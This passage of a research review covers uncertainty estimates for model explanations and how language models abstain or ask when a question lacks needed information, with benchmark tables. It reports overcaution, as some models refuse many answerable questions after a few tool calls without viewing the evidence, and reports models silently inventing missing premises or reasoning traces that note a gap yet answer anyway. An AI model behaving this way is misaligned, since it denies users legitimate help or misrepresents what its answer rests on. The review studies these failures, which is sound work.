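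In the earlier example, a hospital stored the same lactate result in columns A and B. One network might compute 3 × A, another 3 × B, and a third 1.5 × A + 1.5 × B. All three give every patient the same prediction, but for a lactate of 4 and an average of 2, column A's attribution with independent draws is 6, 0 or 3, depending on the network. An error bar calculated for one network does not include this variation between networks. If the lactate is missing, imputing it adds more uncertainty, which Rubin's rules measure.

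### Error bars for sampling

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, from Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, measure the sampling error. Like LIME, they fit a linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies, but they treat the fit as a statistical estimate:

$$f(z)=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

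Here $z$ records which features a copy keeps, $\phi$ contains the scores, and $\pi(z)$ is the copy's weight. $\varepsilon$ is the part of the output that the linear model does not reproduce. Bayesian regression gives a range of plausible values for each score. With the same weights, the centre of the range is the ordinary LIME or SHAP score.

For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict rearrest, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, the defendant's sex was clearly the most important feature. The variance of a score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of copies, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many. Slack and colleagues use this relationship to estimate how many more copies a user needs. For images of the digit 4, the number ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest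 precision they tested, and up to 20,000 at stricter levels.

To check the 95% intervals, they computed them from 100 copies and counted how often they contained the score from 10,000 copies. The models were random forests on two tabular datasets and convolutional networks on digits and photographs. Across the datasets and image classes, coverage was 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. These are good results, but the "true" score came from the same explanation method with more copies. The test therefore shows that the intervals measure sampling error well, but not whether the method converges to a faithful explanation.

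### How more sampling can make a wrong score look certain

Suppose a model adds 3 points of risk per unit of lactate. A patient's lactate is 4 and the average on the ward is 2, so the attribution should be 6 points. But the explanation software draws its substitute values from another hospital's records, where the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.

| Substitute values drawn | Estimated attribution | 95% interval |
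|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 2.94 to 3.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 2.994 to 3.006 |

The interval shrinks towards zero width around the wrong value, although the estimates would vary slightly between runs. The same happens with missingness bias, because adding more copies with black patches only gives a more precise measurement of the network's response to black patches.

A linear fit can also be wrong however many samples it uses. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for the phrase "not bad", 0 for either word alone, and 1 for an empty text. If LIME weights these four versions equally, the average output is 0.5 with or without each word, so both words get an importance score of 0. With enough sampled copies, the interval around each score becomes very narrow, even though deleting either word from the phrase changes the output from 1 to 0.

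Slack and colleagues prove in general that, as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty of the scores goes to zero, while the estimate of $\varepsilon$ converges to the misfit of the linear model. In the two-word example, a typical misfit of 0.5 would remain, so a user who looked at it would know that the scores describe the classifier badly. In the lactate example, the linear model fits perfectly, so there is no such warning.

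### An ensemble of explainers

In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) train a second network, the explainer, to produce the attributions. For each training example, they mask one feature at a time and record how much the main model's loss rises. If masking lactate raises the loss by 0.3 and masking blood pressure raises it by 0.1, their shares of the total rise are 0.75 and 0.25. The explainer learns to predict these shares from the input alone, so it can explain a new case in one run, without a label. Preparing its training data takes longer, requiring 56,000 runs of the main model for 1,000 patients with 55 variables.

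Schwab and Karlen get error bars for explanations by training several explainers, each on a random resample of the training data. The median of the explainers' outputs is the importance score, and their spread gives the interval. They tested this on 100 unseen images with a network that tells the digits 8 and 3 apart. For the most important pixels, they compared the width of each interval with the error in the pixel's rank, using masking to find the correct rank. With only five explainers, the interval widths correlated with the errors significantly more than random widths did (p < 0.001), and the correlation was stronger with 100 explainers.

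A correlation between interval width and error is a weaker result than coverage, because intervals can be widest where the errors are largest and still all be ten times too narrow. The error bars also reflect only how much the explainers learned from limited data. The main model stays fixed, and every explainer learns from the same kind of masking, so they all share any missingness bias.

### Error bars that depend on the decision boundary

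*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) accounts for a source of uncertainty that the other two methods leave out. Near a winding decision boundary, two similar patients can have very different explanations, so an explanation for one is poor evidence about the other. The paper's method, GPEC, fits a Gaussian process to explanations of known cases and uses the process's variance for a new case as the uncertainty of that case's explanation.

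The method first samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distances between them along the boundary. A winding boundary makes these distances longer, which lowers the similarity $k$ of the inputs nearby. With a single known explanation and $k$ scaled to be at most 1, the variance is

$$1-\frac{k^2}{1+s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the sampling variance of the known explanation, for instance from BayesSHAP. Without sampling error, a similarity of 0.9 gives a variance of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. If $s^2$ is 0.1, the variance at a similarity of 0.9 rises to 0.26.

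Hill and colleagues tested whether simplifying the model reduces the uncertainty. They penalised the number of leaves in boosted trees and the size of the weights in neural networks. The table shows the average uncertainty with no penalty and with the strongest one. The methods use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Boosted trees, German credit data | Neural network, handwritten digits |
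|---|---|---|
| GPEC | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.236 → 0.078 |
| BayesSHAP | 0.019 → 0.018 | 0.025 → 0.008 |
| BayesLIME | 0.085 → 0.045 | 2.452 → 0.737 |
| CXPlain | 0.00017 → 0.00043 | 0.000001 → 0.000086 |

On the credit data, GPEC responded most strongly. On the digits, the values for GPEC, BayesSHAP and BayesLIME all fell by roughly two thirds, so GPEC's advantage there is small. For a larger network on colour photographs, GPEC's value fell only from 0.029 to 0.028. Once trained, GPEC took 13 seconds for 100 digits, while BayesSHAP took almost 12 hours.

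The test confirms that GPEC responds to complexity, as designed, but it does not show that explanations with high uncertainty are wrong. In the earlier example with laboratory values of 1.01 and 1.00, the gradient was faithful but unstable, and a wide GPEC interval would warn a doctor of the instability.

| Method | Source of doubt it measures |
|---|---|
| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP | Sampling of altered copies |
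| CXPlain | Limited data for training the explainer |
| GPEC | Changes in the explanation near a complex boundary, plus sampling |
| The same explanation with other reference data | Choice of reference data |
| Explanations of several retrained networks | Choice among models that fit equally well |

The last two rows need no special method, but they multiply the cost.

### Do the error bars widen on shifted or incomplete inputs?

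The main experiments with BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain did not use shifted data. The closest evidence comes from Hill and colleagues, who mapped the uncertainty of explanations for models with only two features, including in regions away from the training points. The error bars of BayesSHAP, BayesLIME and CXPlain barely varied across the maps. GPEC's uncertainty rose both near bends in the decision boundary and far from the training points, while an ordinary Gaussian process's uncertainty rose only with distance from those points. The models were small and mostly boosted trees, so the maps are only suggestive for deep networks.

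Error bars are also likely to be narrow on some unfamiliar inputs. If all the altered copies of an input lie in a region far from the training data where the network's confidence stays close to 1, their outputs barely differ, and BayesLIME will estimate scores near zero with very little sampling error. CXPlain's explainers could disagree on such an input, but as with deep ensembles, this isn't guaranteed, because they share their design and most of their training data.

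In the earlier example, the plausible values of a missing urea result gave attributions from about −8 to 8. BayesSHAP would treat a filled-in urea value as measured, and its interval would shrink to a single value because the model is linear. Rubin's rules would restore the wider range, using the BayesSHAP variance as the variance within each imputed record.

### Finding a similar input with less uncertainty

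Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, argue that an uncertain prediction may depend on accidents such as the network's random starting parameters. They therefore propose explaining why the network is uncertain instead of explaining the prediction. For a classifier, they measure uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08 bits.

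CLUE searches for an input that resembles the original but has lower entropy. Changing the input directly could produce meaningless noise that happens to make the network confident. CLUE therefore uses a generative model $g$, which turns a short code $z$ into a realistic input, and solves

$$\min_z\;H\bigl(y\mid g(z)\bigr)+d\bigl(g(z),x_0\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original input $x_0$. The search starts from the code for $x_0$ and follows the gradient through both models. For a badly written digit, the result might be the same digit with a clearer lower half, and the changed pixels show which part made the network uncertain. One input can have several such answers. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends the method to return a varied set.

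In a test on artificial data with known uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues compared how much uncertainty each method explained away with how far it changed the input. CLUE was best in four of ten comparisons, including both comparisons on digit images. Another method, which replaced masked features with plausible values, was also best in four, mainly on datasets with few features.

The user study gave a clearer result. Participants saw one case on which a network was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE produced the certain case, 62% when it was chosen either by people or at random, and 53% when it came from following the gradient of the uncertainty. Each version had only ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning. They were predicting the network's behaviour,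 so the study does not show that CLUE would help a doctor make a better diagnosis.

CLUE also depends on its generative model. If that model is too simple to reproduce an input, the explanation includes changes unrelated to the network's uncertainty. This could be a particular problem on shifted data, because the generative model, like the network, is trained on data from before the shift.

### Dividing the uncertainty among the features

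*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) applies the Shapley formula to uncertainty instead of the prediction. In its motivating example, an outcome has mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. An ordinary attribution assigns all the importance to $X$, although $Z$ determines how wide a prediction interval should be.

For a classifier, the method explains the entropy of the model's output instead of the output itself. Suppose the entropy is 0.4 bits on average, 0.8 when only lactate is known, 0.5 when only blood pressure is known, and 0.9 when both are known. Lactate then accounts for 0.4 of the extra 0.5 bits and blood pressure for 0.1. With several networks or Monte Carlo dropout, one can also separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If four runs all give a probability of 0.5, the 1 bit of entropy is aleatoric.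 If two runs give 0 and two give 1, the average is still 0.5, but the 1 bit is epistemic.

Attributing a model's uncertainty to its features can overlook the uncertainty caused by a missing value. Suppose half of patients have a high lactate and a predicted risk of 0.95, and half have a low lactate and a predicted risk of 0.05. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits. For a patient whose lactate hasn't been measured, the average risk is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, so a blood test would remove 0.71 bits. But in their experiments, Watson and colleagues averaged the entropies of the possible predictions, which gives 0.29 bits both before and after the test, so lactate's attribution is zero. They also define a version that uses the entropy of the averaged prediction and would attribute the full reduction to lactate, but it is harder to compute.

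The paper illustrates the method on deep networks with a few digits and film reviews. In one review, the uncertainty came from a sentence saying that the film was not great cinema but very entertaining. The tests under shift and with missing values used XGBoost:

- **Shift:** the researchers added a little noise to one feature of the test data in each of four datasets. The changed feature received large positive or negative attributions, even though its values rarely left the training range.
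- **Missing values:** in simulated data, five of ten features determined how variable the outcome was. With half of all values deleted at random, the method still ranked those five above the others better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.682.

The method can therefore help find the source of a shift, at least if the shift affects one feature and changes the model's entropy. The dispute about reference data also applies to this method, and Watson and colleagues leave the user to settle it.

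### What these explanations inherit from a miscalibrated model

Both methods explain the uncertainty in the model's output, whether or not that uncertainty is justified. In the earlier example, a laboratory reports lactate in the wrong unit, which lowers the entropy of the prediction from 0.66 bits to almost zero. A Shapley attribution would credit lactate with making the model more certain, even though the lactate value is wrong.

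CLUE would give no explanation for this patient. Antorán and colleagues apply it only to the roughly 20% of inputs with the highest uncertainty and suggest ordinary attributions for the rest, so confident errors would receive an ordinary attribution and no warning.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Thuy and Benoit treat an uncertainty estimate as a kind of explanation because it helps users judge when to trust a prediction. It does not show which features are responsible, so it cannot replace an attribution. Its practical use is rejection, in which a person handles the cases where the model is most uncertain.

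They trained small networks on data from 2,000 students in an online programming course to predict who would earn a certificate. They then tested the networks on other students in the same course, on the next year's course, and on a course about ancient Greek heroes at another university.

| Accuracy | Same course | Next year | Different course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.2% | 63.9% | 27.9% |
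| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.8% | 84.4% | 45.1% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 88.5% | 84.9% | 31.0% |

On the different course, the single network became more confident and was usually wrong. Many of its predictions had an uncertainty of exactly zero, so rejecting the most uncertain cases amounted to random rejection and did not improve accuracy. Total uncertainty rose for the ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. After rejecting 95% of the students, the ensemble was right about 95% of the rest, compared with 80% for Monte Carlo dropout.

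A system that rejects 95% of its cases leaves nearly all the work to people. Thuy and Benoit also count how often the system makes the right choice, by keeping a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one. The ensemble did best when it rejected 80% of cases, making the right choice 80% of the time. Since 69% of its predictions were wrong, rejecting everything would have scored 69%. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were informative, but the gain was modest. Finding the best rejection rate also required the true outcomes, which a user would not have for a new course.

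Rejection helps only if the person does better than the model on the cases it hands over. Suppose a model hands 20 patients to a doctor and would have been right about 12 of them. If the doctor also finds these cases hard and is right about 11, the handover makes the results slightly worse. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research that had this problem because users struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence.

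### Does showing both outputs improve decisions?

Fan (2025) argues in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* that doctors need explanations and uncertainty estimates together. A surgeon may want to know whether the doubt comes from too few similar patients, a flaw in the image or the model itself, but a single confidence score does not distinguish these. The argument is reasonable, but user experiments give it only limited support.

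*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises research showing that explanations could make people accept more AI recommendations without improving their performance beyond what confidence scores alone achieved. Hedged wording made people accept fewer recommendations but did not improve accuracy either. People did not become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones in either case.

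Measuring people's decisions is a better way to evaluate an explanation than asking how they feel about it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who saw text explanations thought the system was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.272). Even a significant increase would have been good only if the system was accurate enough to justify it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a better design, which reveals information in stages to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. It concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task and recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors.

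*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of an AI's answer, explanations of its uncertainty, and a numerical uncertainty alone. Participants could also open the documents the AI had based its answer on. They overwhelmingly rated these documents the most useful source, whichever explanation they saw and whether or not the AI was right. Those who said they relied less on the AI were more likely to use the documents, while those who said they relied on it more tended to use its explanations. On a hospital ward, the closest equivalent is the patient's record, provided it distinguishes measured values from those the software filled in.

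## Do language models notice that a question lacks needed information?

Language models often notice that information is missing, but many then answer anyway. The strongest models of 2026 usually decline to answer when a document or set of satellite images lacks the needed evidence, although some also decline many questions that can be answered. If someone removes the correct option from a multiple-choice question, even recent models often pick a wrong one.

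### Incomplete questions and unfamiliar questions

A language model's input has no fixed list of features, so no mask records what is missing. A question may omit a premise, a request may have two readings, or an attached document or video may not contain the evidence needed to answer. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or states the dose for a given weight, such as 50 mg for a 10 kg dog. A reply of only "50 mg" assumes a weight without saying so.

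Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, call a question answerable if its context supports exactly one valid answer. An unfamiliar question can meet this definition. For example, the standard dose of a rare drug has one correct value even if the model never learned it, and more training data could supply it, so the model should answer with suitable confidence. But if a question depends on a particular dog's weight and doesn't state it, no amount of training data would reveal it, so the model should abstain or ask.

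Models can also mistake a gap in their knowledge for a false premise. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions whose answers come from pages published after a cut-off date. When models had no documents, 32.4% of their responses to these questions denied the premise, for instance by claiming that an event had not happened. With one round of document search, the figure was 13.8%. Such a denial is a definite claim made without evidence, though it may look cautious.

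### Four measures of confidence

Researchers obtain a language model's confidence in four main ways:

- **Token probabilities:** for a multiple-choice question, one reads the probabilities of the letters A to E as the next token, rescales them to add up to 1 and takes the largest. Some providers do not reveal these probabilities.
- **Stated confidence:** the prompt asks the model to give a percentage or a number between 0 and 1 with its answer.
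- **Agreement:** one asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer appears. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses ten samples.
- **Semantic entropy:** one groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares, with the same formula that CLUE applies to class probabilities.

Sampled answers can all agree even when the question doesn't contain enough information to support them. In an example from Gu and colleagues, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats 2 slices. The task is to find how many slices are left, but the original number is not given. The answer would be 3 if the pizza had 12 slices, a tempting assumption because 12 divides by both 3 and 4, but it would be 8 if the pizza had 24. Suppose a model is sampled ten times, and six answers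 are "3 slices" and four are "Three slices are left". Their entropy is 0.97 bits when they are grouped by exact wording, but zero when they are grouped by meaning.

The table compares this with an invented question about the year in which a little-known bridge opened.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices left | 3 (ten times) | 100% | 0 bits | Ask how many slices the pizza had |
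| Year the bridge opened | 1912 (five), 1915 (three), 1921 (two) | 50% | 1.49 bits | Answer with low confidence |

A system that abstains when entropy is high would give the unsupported answer and decline to answer the answerable question. Sampling reveals a missing premise only if the model fills the gap differently across samples, for example by assuming 12 slices in some and 24 in others. When the model makes the same assumption in every sample, the result resembles single imputation.

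### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others need more recent information, lack context or leave the user's intention unclear. The researchers made incomplete versions of three mathematics and science datasets by deleting everything before the final question in each problem. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A smaller language model classified each response as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

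Models abstained on anywhere from nearly all unanswerable questions in one dataset to almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to how often they abstained.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Allowing one of the reasoning models a longer trace made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. The researchers suspect that training that rewards definite, correct answers pushes models to always give a definite answer.

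This conclusion rests on only two pairs of models, but a later experiment partly supports it. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, scored responses to incomplete problems from 0 for silently inventing an answer to 100 for asking for the missing premise. They then trained models only on solvable problems, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3. Both had already received some training on incomplete problems, so part of the drop may come from forgetting that training. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such training, rose from 3.3 to 6.2.

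The training seems to have changed the model's default behaviour more than its ability to recognise missing information. Tong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on a separate set of unanswerable mathematics problems, with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. The model scored 73 out of 100 for correct abstention before the training on solvable problems and 74 afterwards.

### Which findings have newer models overtaken?

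Frontier models now rarely answer questions that a supplied text leaves unanswered, so the finding that even the best models fail on most kinds of unanswerable question is out of date for this kind. *AbstentionBench* includes SQuAD 2.0, in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of these unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without further training answered 29% to 51%. However, SQuAD 2.0 has been public since 2018, so the models may have learned from its questions.

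*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about how land changed across four decades of satellite images. Models can call tools, such as one for viewing an image. Twelve of the questions lack enough evidence to answer, and each model tried these three times. The table also shows how often models abstained on recognition questions, where abstaining counts as wrong.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (of 36 runs) | Abstained on recognition questions |
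|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

Twelve questions are too few to separate the models near the top, but the differences in the last column are large. The three models that abstained perfectly on the unanswerable questions also refused many answerable ones. They usually refused after two or three tool calls and without viewing an image, whereas runs that ended in an answer took five to ten calls. These models apparently gave up before looking at the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol show that a model can abstain reliably without refusing many answerable questions.

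Language models often choose an answer even when none of the options is correct. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removes the correct answers from the options, so the right response is to decline. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an answer in 17% of these cases on a reading test and in 54% on a medical test with images. Qwen models did so in 90% to 100% of cases on every test.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. The increase was statistically significant for two of them, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra already abstained on 63% of questions when the correct option was present, so its high abstention rate is weak evidence that it noticed the change. The models may also know too little Arctic science to recognize that the correct option is missing.

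Several recent reasoning models abstain reliably when evidence is missing, so reasoning training does not always prevent this. But the newer tests do not compare each model with a version that lacks reasoning training, so they cannot show whether it still harms abstention while other training makes up for the harm.

### Does confidence fall when a video loses frames?

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, removed evidence from the input, whereas most studies of distribution shift change how an input looks but leave the answer in it. He gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with six. In further tests, the six frames came only from the first half of the video or only from the second. He obtained stated confidence and token probabilities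 with separate prompts, so accuracy differs between the two.

| Frames | Stated confidence, accuracy | Token probability, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 0.818, 0.764 | 0.871, 0.824 |
| Six, spread over the video | 0.786, 0.726 | 0.876, 0.813 |
| Six, first half only | 0.792, 0.743 | 0.861, 0.773 |
| Six, second half only | 0.800, 0.747 | 0.872, 0.787 |

Ortiz tested whether the model becomes less confident when it has less evidence by comparing its confidence on the same questions before and after removing frames. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the share of answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 fell only from 64% to 55%. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, that share rose from 61% to 63%. He concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence.

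The table does not support as strong a conclusion about stated confidence. Confidence should fall as much as the chance of being right, and accuracy fell by only about four points because six frames were often enough. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 to 6 points in all four conditions, so on average it tracked the drop in accuracy quite well. Models can still answer many questions by other means even when all the evidence is removed. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96% of questions in a reading test correctly with the passage and 67% without it.

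The token probabilities are better evidence for Ortiz's claim. Their average exceeded accuracy by 5 points with all the frames and by almost 9 points when half of the video was missing. This result is only suggestive because it comes from 300 questions and one model. A better test would use questions for which someone had checked that the removed frames contained the only evidence for the answer.

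Ortiz also tested a threshold that rejects answers with a stated confidence below 0.71. With the full set of frames, it cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, but the system then answered only 64% of the questions. The threshold removed about 52 wrong answers and 53 right ones. With six frames, the error rate among accepted answers was almost the same, at 9.3%, but the share of questions answered fell to 54%. The error rate did not hold steady for every type of question. On questions that ask what, who or where, the system still answered 81 of 100, but its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.4%.

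By contrast, heavier image compression, which is closer to an ordinary distribution shift, raised the overall error rate by only 0.6 points. Ortiz proposes that a system should limit its confidence to what the available evidence supports, but he does not test a way to calculate that limit.

### When the reasoning mentions the gap

A model may note in its reasoning trace that a premise is missing, yet ignore this in its final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the traces than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

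Gu and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving incomplete questions to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The questions came from a set of mathematics problems with missing premises and from four parts of *AbstentionBench*, including the medical one. A language model judged whether each response recognised the missing information, and a separate judgement recorded whether the final answer was an abstention. People checked 200 abstentions and found that every one had identified the gap, so the results fall into three groups.

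| Share of incomplete questions | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap not recognised | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Gap recognised, but question answered | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |

When the models recognised that information was missing, they still answered about 60% of the time. But in most of the failures they had not recognised the gap, so only making models act on their doubts would not fix most of the failures. The true share of unrecognised gaps may be higher, because the judge was told that information was missing and could have been too quick to count a vague remark as recognition.

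A rule that abstains whenever the trace contains doubt would also be too broad. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the traces in their assessment, more of the apparent abstentions were on answerable questions. Some reasoning models learn to double-check their own steps, so their traces contain doubt about problems they go on to solve.

A trace is an explanation that the model writes, and like any other explanation it can be unfaithful. If the trace for the pizza problem contains "assume 12 slices" and the answer is 3, the trace appears to show what the answer depends on. One could test this by changing 12 to 24 in the trace and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays at 3 instead of changing to 8, the stated assumption did not determine it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer cannot notice the assumption.

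### Teaching models to abstain

The easiest fix is to give the model an instruction. Kirichenko and colleagues described when to abstain in a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. This increased abstention without causing many more refusals of answerable questions. Gu and colleagues instructed their models to check first whether they had all the necessary information. This raised abstention on incomplete questions from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 65.8% for the Qwen model.

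They also trained the models to follow a fixed order, which they call Judge-Then-Solve. The model first lists what the question provides, checks what is missing and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and abstain. The training rewards a response for following this format, acting on its verdict and being right. It penalises refusing to answer a complete question.

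| Model and method | Abstained on incomplete questions | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, instruction | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen, original | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, instruction | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After this training, both models abstained on more than 99% of the questions where they recognised a gap. The Qwen model still missed 27% of the gaps, the same share as with the instruction alone. A user who cannot retrain that model loses little by using the instruction instead.

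Whether the loss on complete questions is acceptable depends on how often users ask incomplete ones. With the training, the DeepSeek model gains 69.9 points on incomplete questions and loses 5.0 on complete ones. If a wrong response to either kind does equal harm, the training is worthwhile when more than about 7% of questions are incomplete, and the threshold for the Qwen model is about the same. It would be lower in a medical setting, where an invented answer can do more harm than a refusal.

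*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lets the user set this balance by stating the reward for abstaining in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.6, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 60%. The model still has to estimate that chance, and the pizza example shows that its estimate can be wrong.

### Teaching models to ask

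An abstention is safe but leaves the user without help. Tong and colleagues therefore trained models to prefer more useful responses. They took solvable problems and removed or changed one necessary condition, which gave them 120,000 incomplete ones. For example, a contest problem originally stated that a right answer earned 5 points and a wrong one cost 2, and the altered version omitted both numbers. Each type of response received a fixed reward:

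| Response to an incomplete problem | Reward in training | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a formula with the unknown as a variable | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 |
| Invents the premise silently | −1.0 | 0 |

On 274 new incomplete problems, GPT-5 scored 20.1 without special training. Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after training with these rewards and 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know". A model that always abstained would score 50, so an average of 51.7 is little evidence that Qwen3-8B had learned to ask. Qwen3-14B did somewhat better, at 57.2. The test also uses the same categories as the training rewards, which favours the method.

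The graded rewards harmed ordinary problem-solving less than training to say "I don't know" did. On standard school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% after training on solvable problems alone, 88.0% after training to say "I don't know" and 91.5% with the graded rewards. The share of incomplete problems in the training data mattered more. In shorter training runs, raising it from 10% to 50% increased the score on incomplete problems from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 92.5% to 82.1%.

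Training does not always involve this trade-off. In *SAGE-QA*, fine-tuning three open-weight models on the task reduced both unsupported answers and unnecessary refusals. In that task, the answer is either in the paragraph or not, and the fine-tuning examples resemble the test questions. Users' own questions vary more, and Tong and colleagues note that the gaps they created artificially may not capture that variety.

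Their test also ends as soon as the model asks its question, so it does not measure whether a user could supply the missing premise or whether the model would then use it correctly. The dog's owner can probably weigh the dog, but a doctor may be unable to obtain an old test result. An answer that covers the plausible values would then help the doctor more than a request for the result.
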